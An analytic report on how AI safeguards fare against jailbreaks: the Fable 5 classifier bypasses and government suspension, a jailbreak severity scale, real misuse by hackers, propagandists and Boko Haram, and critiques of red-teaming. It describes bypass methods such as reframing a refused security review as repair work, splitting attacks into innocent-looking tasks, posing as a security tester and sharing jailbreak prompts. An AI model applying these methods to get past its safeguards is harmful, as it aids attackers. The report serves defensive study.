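Anthropic also tested the safeguards with an automated attacker that could start again whenever the classifiers blocked it. The attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7, each behind its usual safeguards. This is good evidence that the new classifiers were a large improvement, though Anthropic had also trained them on attacks from its own automated systems.

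Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but said in the launch post that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they did much damage. To help with this, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days.

### Pliny's claims

A well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed on X to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. SecurityWeek reports that Pliny described using several AI agents together to get useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also posted screenshots and a supposed copy of the model's system prompt. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a real one would have to get past the core safeguards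 and provide meaningful help.

The screenshots are not enough to settle this. The system prompt is irrelevant because Anthropic publishes its system prompts, and the material on psychological manipulation is irrelevant because the new classifiers don't cover it. The answers about chemistry and hacking are more relevant, but an expert would need to check whether they were correct and went beyond what Opus 4.8 would provide. "Meaningful help" is a sensible criterion, but Anthropic was applying it to its own product.

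In July, Pliny claimed to have a universal technique, which would be much more serious. FAR.AI didn't find one that month, but it tried only known tricks, so its result doesn't refute the claim. To check the claim, an independent tester would have to try Pliny's technique on a wide range of forbidden tasks.

### Amazon's finding and the government's order

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, describes the test in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had asked for her opinion of the researchers' paper. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then used its output, with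 several manual steps, to make scripts that tested the repairs.

The finding could matter to attackers because, as Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*, a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. A list of repairs is therefore also a list of weaknesses in any unrepaired copy of the software.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026). CyberScoop reports that a second researcher's claim also alarmed the administration, which reasoned that if people in the US could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

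The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on June 12. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the US or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

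According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government gave no details of the security concern in its letter, and officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all leading developers from releasing new models. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but it was probably right, because the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks, which are worse than narrow ones, in every system it had tested by December 2025.

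The bypass alone also does not easily explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had removed that model's hacking safeguards for its vetted users, so they had none to bypass.

### What weaker models could do

Anthropic then checked whether Amazon's researchers had obtained anything that other models wouldn't provide. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. At least eight other models could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fairly old model.

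This is strong evidence that the output in Amazon's report was not especially dangerous, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. Amazon used known or planted flaws, many of them apparently easy to find, and a test that weaker models also pass can't measure how much more Fable 5 could do. A better test would check whether the technique lets Fable 5 find flaws in code that otherwise only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but does not report such a test.

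The exploit demonstration also fits poorly with Anthropic's description of the whole episode as routine defensive work. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a list of cybersecurity uses that classifies writing exploits as "high-risk dual use", meaning that it has legitimate uses but Fable 5's classifiers should block it for now. An exploit that Haiku 4.5 can write gives an attacker very little, but the safeguards were still supposed to stop that kind of output.

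### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to that technique. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions, and adaptive attacks broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues retested.

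The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how much more often, so outsiders can't judge whether the classifier's benefit justifies the extra errors. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find all the flaws in Amazon's report, so a user blocked while looking for simple flaws like these may get much the same answer anyway. The new classifier is therefore useful mainly if the technique could also have revealed flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find, a possibility Amazon's test couldn't check.

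Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure counts against her first prediction, at least for this technique, but the extra false alarms support the second. Anthropic's list classes fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, and it classes finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. In July, Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from working.

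CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This account is second-hand and gives no figures, but it matters because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the government had less reason to suspend the model.

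On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks. CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement with the Commerce Department, so the new classifier may not have been the only reason the government lifted the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

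### Safety margins and three kinds of jailbreak

Anthropic's main argument that the bypass was minor depends on what it calls a safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, all the really dangerous ones score at least 70, and a certain disguise lowers any request's score by 20. If the classifier blocks everything from 70 up, the disguise lets through requests that would otherwise score 70 to 89, all of which may be dangerous. Lowering the threshold to 40 means the disguise lets through only requests that would otherwise score 40 to 59, none of which is really dangerous. But the lower threshold also blocks honest users' requests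 that score 40 to 69, and it works only against weak disguises. A disguise that lowered scores by 60 would let through almost everything.

Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks from two less serious kinds. A minor jailbreak gets the model to comply with requests in the safety margin, or sometimes with ambiguous requests just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do a specific harmful thing. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor.

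That is reasonable for Amazon's bypass, except perhaps for the exploit demonstration, but it is hard to reconcile with the UK institute's results, which included several steps of malicious activity in a row. Anthropic said on June 12 that nobody had told it of a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result, which is also hard to reconcile with those results. Anthropic may have been thinking only of reports made after the launch. Even so, a developer that decides where its own safety margin ends can describe quite serious failures as minor.

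### Scoring the bypass

Anthropic is now drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Part of the problem in June was that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how severe a jailbreak was. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get a provisional level.

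The last column below estimates how Amazon's bypass would do, based on the published accounts:

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, if weaker models can do everything it unlocks |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on | Fairly low: several flaws, but similar tasks |
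| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Medium: simple wording, but several manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | High: easy to stumble on, and soon in the news |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria. This is sensible, because even an easy jailbreak does no extra harm if everything it provides is available elsewhere. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw then, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero now because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

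The rating of Amazon's bypass therefore depends almost entirely on its score for capability gain. If the technique could get Fable 5 to find flaws that other models miss, that score would be well above zero, and the bypass's high discoverability would make it even more dangerous. The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the score is zero for the flaws Amazon tried, but not for harder ones.

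Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the developer has no quick way to stop the jailbreak. Moussouris's claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour would therefore be a reason to treat it as more severe, though probably not if the attacker gains nothing from it.

The scale is also a poor measure of how well a developer's safeguards work, so assessing Anthropic's classifiers requires a separate measure. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could be rated less severe because a competitor released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even if Fable 5's own safeguards had not changed. Lowering the rating in that case is correct for estimating the extra harm from a jailbreak, and FAR.AI focuses on the weakest of the leading models for the same reason.

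### Overreaction or failure?

About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to Kahn. They argued that the models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order took useful tools away from defenders. Many of them worked with such tools, so their view of what other models could do deserves weight. But they judged the jailbreak secondhand. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. Anthropic had chosen her to review it, though she said in an Atlantic article quoted by Willison that the company was not paying her.

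Security writer Bruce Schneier took the opposite view in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had added guardrails to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks, but "that restriction was bypassed within days".

Schneier is right in the ordinary sense of "bypassed", because Fable 5 refused a task and then did much the same task when the researchers described it differently. But Amazon's finding doesn't contradict Anthropic's main claim, which was that testers had found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic had not claimed that nobody could get past a refusal by rewording the request. Later tests suggest that Fable 5 was relatively well defended, although FAR.AI did its testing after Anthropic had added the new classifier.

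The order still looks like an overreaction to what Amazon found. The UK institute had already got further past the same safeguards, and Anthropic had published those results on launch day. If they did not justify withdrawing the model, a method of finding simple flaws probably didn't either. The government could also have asked for a better classifier while letting vetted users keep Mythos 5. Officials may have had other evidence, but they did not include it in their letter to Anthropic.

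Some critics suspected political motives. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility towards Anthropic raised questions about whether the order was based on objective security concerns. An unnamed source in an Axios report, cited by Kahn, suggested that Anthropic had made matters worse by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". The word of one opposition senator and one anonymous source isn't enough to establish why the government acted. Warner also wanted decisions like this to follow clear rules and consistent standards. In June 2026, neither the government nor the industry had an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a model has to be withdrawn.

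## What misuse of deployed systems shows

The evidence so far has come mainly from people who tested safeguards to find their weaknesses. AI companies also publish accounts of the spies, criminals and propagandists they catch using their models, and a Cambridge researcher has interviewed former terrorists about their use of chatbots. Only real cases can prove that people attack these systems for harmful purposes, but such cases are much harder to count than test results.

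### Hackers who misled Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

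Claude's training kept the attackers from getting help just by asking. They had to claim that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked innocent. Glukhov and colleagues had described this weakness two years earlier.

Claude's refusals had not stopped the attack, but it went on long enough for monitoring to detect it. At the campaign's peak, the group sent several requests a second, far more than a person could type. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and warning affected organisations. But the group had already stolen data, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams, which banning Claude accounts does not undo.

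Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported having passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. These mistakes came from the model's limited ability, not from a safeguard, and better models will probably make fewer of them.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other security teams could look for on their own networks. The 80% to 90% figure rests on the company's reading of its own logs. Anthropic had some reason to understate the episode, since its safeguards had failed, and some to exaggerate it, since the report presents Claude as crucial for defending against such attacks.

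Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, is easier to check because it includes technical traces. In one case, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Microsoft published its own report on one of the group's methods in July 2026, so at least part of the account has outside support.

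According to Anthropic, attackers of every kind it investigated, including lone individuals, now work much as the Chinese group did. Some also make account bans less effective by using stolen access keys, so their requests appear to the AI company to come from a legitimate customer. One criminal stole a victim's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

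The only case involving Claude Fable or Mythos models was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is weak evidence that their stronger safeguards worked, because Fable 5 was on general sale for only about two of the nine months and the report can't include misuse that Anthropic failed to notice.

### Propagandists who used ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026) describes two covert political campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. Russian operators ran the larger one, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They controlled a fake research centre there and recruited local staff who apparently didn't know who they were working for.

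OpenAI does not allow access to ChatGPT from Russia, but the operators got around this with VPNs, which hide a user's location. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and that some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their bosses. A request for a progress report gives little reason for refusal, so stricter refusals would not have stopped most of this work. But the reports also gave OpenAI a description of the whole operation. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, says in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that taking this shortcut helped get the operators caught.

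Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators also took credit in their reports for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI still placed the campaign in Category 5 on a six-level scale of how far such operations spread, higher than any other campaign it has disrupted.

That rating depends largely on one incident. The operators claimed to have impersonated a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported one such event, and a Polish article about it led a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. Anyone can check those reports, but the evidence linking the event to the Russian operators comes from OpenAI's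 records and the operators' boasts.

The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write to editors. The articles appeared over about 15 months, from July 2025 to October 2026, but we can't tell from these dates when OpenAI first noticed the campaign.

Outsiders could check more of this campaign. Antoniuk notes that OpenAI didn't identify the publications, but reporters found some of them. NBC News, cited by NPR, counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in Middle East Monitor, a British site. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes screenshots, supplied by OpenAI, in which Instagram's own location data placed one invented American writer's account in Iran.

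How much ChatGPT added is less clear. OpenAI thinks both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, but that ChatGPT made some of the work easier. Linvill sees a larger benefit for the Iranians, who would have struggled a few years ago to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. Their batches of ChatGPT-generated social media comments got little attention.

ChatGPT sometimes refuses to help with influence operations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would not help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The person may still have found help elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people running such operations may use different AI models for different parts of the work, and OpenAI sees only what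 they ask its own models.

### What former Boko Haram members described

On July 10, 2026, the University of Cambridge published a report by Antonia Juelich on how Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, uses AI. The report's main finding, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, is that members used chatbots before, during and after missions, and not only for propaganda. Juelich conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

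The former members named most well-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Both of the movement's factions had set up AI units. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the Islamic State group had trained Boko Haram commanders to get around safety filters. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's conclusion that AI had helped users plan attacks and design explosive devices, and that users had "successfully circumvented some safeguards".

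Interviews can reveal misuse that wouldn't appear in any company's logs, such as questions put to an open-weight model on a private computer. But interviews are hard to get. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and explains in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that persuading people to discuss the subject took a lot of trust-building.

But the evidence is testimony, and former fighters may exaggerate, misremember or repeat what they heard from others. Those willing to talk may also not be typical. Several people describing the same AI unit is good evidence that it existed, but much weaker evidence that a particular chatbot gave correct bomb-making instructions. Accounts from 27 people from one movement also can't show how many terrorists elsewhere use AI.

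The interviews also can't measure uplift. One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). He may well be right, but a manual or an experienced bomb-maker might have given him the same accuracy.

It is also unclear which versions of the chatbots the fighters used. The Washington Examiner dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026, while Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024. Former members can describe only what they saw before they left. One recalled typing in a question about making a bomb and simply getting an answer. That is believable for an early chatbot, since the UK AI Security Institute found in 2024 that some models answered harmful questions without any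 jailbreak. But it is weak evidence about the best-guarded models of 2026.

Juelich told the news agency AFP, in an interview carried by eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that terrorist groups had adopted AI much faster and more systematically than researchers had thought. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more cautious. It expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and says many claims rest on speculation. The two views are compatible, because a group can use chatbots every day, for jobs such as fixing weapons, without becoming able to do anything entirely new.

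### Jailbreaks that users share

Most people who jailbreak a chatbot use a method someone else invented. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *"Do Anything Now"*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and websites, and in public datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. They classified 1,405, or about 9%, as jailbreaks. The sample includes only prompts that people chose to publish, so it doesn't show what share of chatbot conversations are attacks.

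The five most effective prompts had a success rate of 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days. It may not have worked for all of that time, because a prompt can stay on a website for years after a developer has blocked it. The researchers also found 28 accounts that had kept improving their jailbreaks for over 100 days, so blocking one version may only lead users to write another.

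Old jailbreaks now hold up much less well against the best-defended models, such as the Claude models in the 2026 Italian study. But many published tricks still worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when FAR.AI tried them that July. How long a shared jailbreak keeps working therefore depends heavily on which company's model it targets.

People with violent aims also share prompts. DW reports that Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, two researchers who track online extremism, saw extremists on Telegram exchanging prompts, discussing how to get the answers they wanted from chatbots, and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Their observations show that extremists want such prompts, but not how often the prompts work.

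### Long conversations without an attacker

Safeguards can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat them. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it gives an answer that breaks its rules.

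OpenAI is saying that each answer becomes more likely to fail as a conversation goes on, a pattern researchers later found in some open-weight models. The admission is credible because it hurt the company, though OpenAI did not say how often its safeguards failed at different conversation lengths. One possible cause is mismatched generalisation, where a model trained mostly on short examples may not be as cautious by the two-hundredth message.

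OpenAI has since reported, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. It later gave the model short summaries of safety-related context, and reports that "safe-response performance" on GPT-5.5 Instant then rose by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

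Percentages like these don't show the starting point. If the 52% is a relative rise in the share of safe responses, that share can't have been above 66% before, because 1.52 × 66% is about 100%. So at least a third of the earlier responses in the harm-to-others cases would have been unsafe. OpenAI presumably chose difficult cases, and unsafe responses would be far rarer in everyday use. The company still describes recognising risk that builds up over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

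Some of these failures have led to lawsuits. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports Iowa's allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds the claim that ChatGPT has helped users plan mass shootings. Florida had sued in June. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings.

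The eight states have yet to prove these allegations. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. It wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. It also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but that average doesn't rule out the unusually long conversations where OpenAI said the danger lies. If 99 teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and one used it for five hours, the average would be about 13 minutes.

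The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties. Some also want limits on self-improving AI, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A court could find that OpenAI misled consumers without deciding how often its safeguards fail. Researchers may learn more from the evidence than from the rulings, since a trial could make public internal documents and whole conversations that only OpenAI and the users have seen.

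### The missing attempts

Public reports of misuse include only the cases that somebody detected and chose to publish. Nobody knows how many people tried and gave up, or how many succeeded unnoticed, so these reports cannot establish a success rate.

A company that looks harder for misuse can appear less safe. Suppose 10,000 people try to misuse company A's model and A detects 1% of them, while 1,000 try to misuse company B's model and B detects half. A can report 100 cases and B can report 500, although ten times as many people tried to misuse A's model.

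The cases that companies detect also differ from those they miss. The Chinese hackers were detected because their attack went on so long, and the Russians left OpenAI a written record of theirs as it progressed. Someone who needs only three answers and then closes the account leaves much less evidence. No company suspended GAO's undercover testers before the testers had a plan.

Companies publish only a small selection of the misuse they detect. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, while its public reports describe a handful of operations in detail. Most of the bans may have had nothing to do with serious misuse, because Anthropic also bans users for breaking its commercial terms or its rules on supported countries. The company says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable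 and novel ones. They show what skilled attackers do, but are nearly useless for estimating how common such attackers are.

### Few disasters so far

Millions of people can use capable chatbots, yet most of the documented harm consists of hacking, fraud and propaganda rather than mass killing. We might expect more disasters by now if safeguards are as easy to get past as many tests suggest. Perhaps layered safeguards work better in practice than in tests, because a real attacker has to avoid detection for longer than a tester does.

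This argument has some merit. Anthropic's monitoring ended the Chinese campaign, and most of the roughly 30 targets had no confirmed break-in. But a few years without a disaster are limited evidence about rare events. If a given kind of disaster happened at random 0.75 times a year on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in the four years since ChatGPT's release. For an ability that models gained only a year ago, there would be the same 5% chance of seeing no disasters so far even if they happened three times a year on average.

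Obstacles other than refusals may also do much to prevent disasters. Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do still need materials, practical skill and time. If refusals were the main thing preventing disasters, models with weak safeguards, such as Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, should already have been involved in some. No such cases are known, which suggests that other obstacles matter a great deal, at least at those models' level of ability. This is weaker evidence about more capable models, which may help people overcome obstacles that less capable ones leave in place.

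## Criticisms of published safety work

Because real misuse is hard to count, most of what people know about safeguards comes from research papers, system cards and red-team reports. Critics object that this work uses vague terms, that its tests may measure the wrong thing, and that companies evaluate their own models. Some think it makes AI look safer than it is, and others think it exaggerates the danger.

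### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that red-teaming comes close to security theatre when companies and regulators offer it as an answer to every possible risk. Security theatre means measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They accept that companies may use red-teaming well in private, but object that nobody has defined what it involves. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times but did not specify who should be on the team, how to organise the work or what to do about the results.

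One study examined six red-teaming exercises from the early years of chatbots. Developers ran five of them, and the sixth took place at the hacker conference DEF CON. Crowdworkers and conference visitors got about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the developers kept testing for six or seven months before release. Testers short of time tended to return to subjects where harmful output was easy to get, so harder subjects may have gone untested. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful output, and none led to a full account of the cost.

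Methods and assumptions varied just as much in the research literature. Of 104 papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks, 20 used manual testing, 42 combined manual testing with AI tools, 14 used automated searches, and 28 involved attacks on a particular part of the system, such as its training data. In some papers the assumed attacker could only type prompts, while in others the attacker could tamper with the model's training.

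None of the six exercises led a company to withhold its model, though a company that can fix a problem may not need to. All six found harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic tests had apparently missed. The bigger problem was that outsiders often couldn't tell whether the company had fixed the behaviour. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra demonstrates that red-teaming need not be just for show, because SecureBio published the refusal rates before and after OpenAI's repair, a clear record that outsiders rarely get.

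CSET recommends several improvements besides testing an unguarded version of the model. One is to measure how much testers have to change a prompt before it gets past the safeguards. This would be easy to calculate but is a poor measure of effort, since a one-word change may take weeks to find and an attacker can copy a long prompt from a forum in seconds. A better suggestion is to test whole products regularly, because a model's risks depend partly on the software it works with. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also criticizes testers for concentrating too narrowly on flaws in models. At least one large company, Microsoft, accepts this point. Its red team reports in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that it tries to imitate real attacks on complete systems.

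CSET also wanted a standards body such as NIST to publish a list of best practices. Companies have since standardised some related practices. By November 2025 at least 12 had published safety frameworks, which describe the tests and precautions they intend to use as their models improve (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). Anthropic and its partners are drafting their severity scale for jailbreaks. But the frameworks mostly cover when a company will test and how it will respond to the results, and the severity scale rates jailbreaks that somebody has already found. Neither covers how a red team should search or how it can decide that it has searched enough.

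### Do safety tests measure general ability?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a company can present gains in capability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" in a 2024 paper of that name and proposed a way to check for it.

They took dozens of models and combined each one's results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single ability score, using the weights that best captured the differences between models. Then they compared the models' order on ability with their order on a safety benchmark. The usual formula for a correlation between two rankings without ties is

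ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with five models:

| Rank on ability | Rank on safety test A | Rank on safety test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
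| 5 | 4 | 4 |

If models' scores on a safety test have a correlation of 0.9 with their general ability, the test adds little to what a general ability test measures. A correlation of −0.1 would mean the scores are almost unrelated to ability. Ren and colleagues found that scores on many popular safety benchmarks correlated strongly with ability, but that scores on tests of jailbreak resistance did so much less strongly. This fits the UK AI Security Institute's later finding of a weak link between ability and resistance to attack.

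A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, though, because a judge that scored answers at random would also produce a correlation near zero. A high correlation doesn't prove that a test is useless either. A model that gives better medical advice as it learns more medicine is safer for patients. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safeguards, in which case capability and safety scores would rise together even if capability did nothing for safety.

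Greater ability can make a model look less safe. Suppose two models each answer 10% of harmful requests, but the stronger model's answers score 0.9 for quality on StrongREJECT's scale and the weaker model's score 0.3. Their average scores are 0.09 and 0.03, so the weaker model looks three times as safe although both refuse equally often. The weaker model does pose less immediate danger, but its developer can't attribute that difference to better safeguards.

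Comparing a model with and without its safeguards avoids most of these difficulties, because the model's underlying ability stays the same. Comparisons between model generations are more likely to have them. For example, GPT-5 Thinking may have complied with OpenAI's Model Spec more often than GPT-4o partly because it was better at following instructions in general.

### Companies that grade themselves

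*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much AI developers disclose by scoring 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models as of May 2025. Two team members answered each question separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then respond.

| What the company published | Companies, out of 13 |
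|---|---|
| Tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| Tests of its risks, by the time of release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards and other mitigations work | 3 |
| Risk tests that outsiders could repeat | 1 |
| Mitigation tests that outsiders could repeat | 0 |

The four companies that reported risk tests on time were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI were not among them.

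The zero in the last row is partly excusable. Wan and colleagues count a test as repeatable only if the company publishes the code and prompts, which for a jailbreak test could mean publishing attacks that work. A company can reasonably refuse to do that, although it could still let a trusted outside group repeat the test. The companies that published no timely risk results at all are much harder to excuse.

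Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for the gap between the first two rows. Good results on ability help to sell a model, whereas results on risk could help people sue the company. This complicates another CSET idea, making developers liable for harm so that they test more thoroughly. Liability might lead companies to test more but publish less, unless the law also required them to disclose the results.

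The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same and the team deliberately made several others stricter. The drop in participation is better evidence. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Some information may be going to governments instead. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations, finds that companies increasingly share information privately while public disclosure remains uneven.

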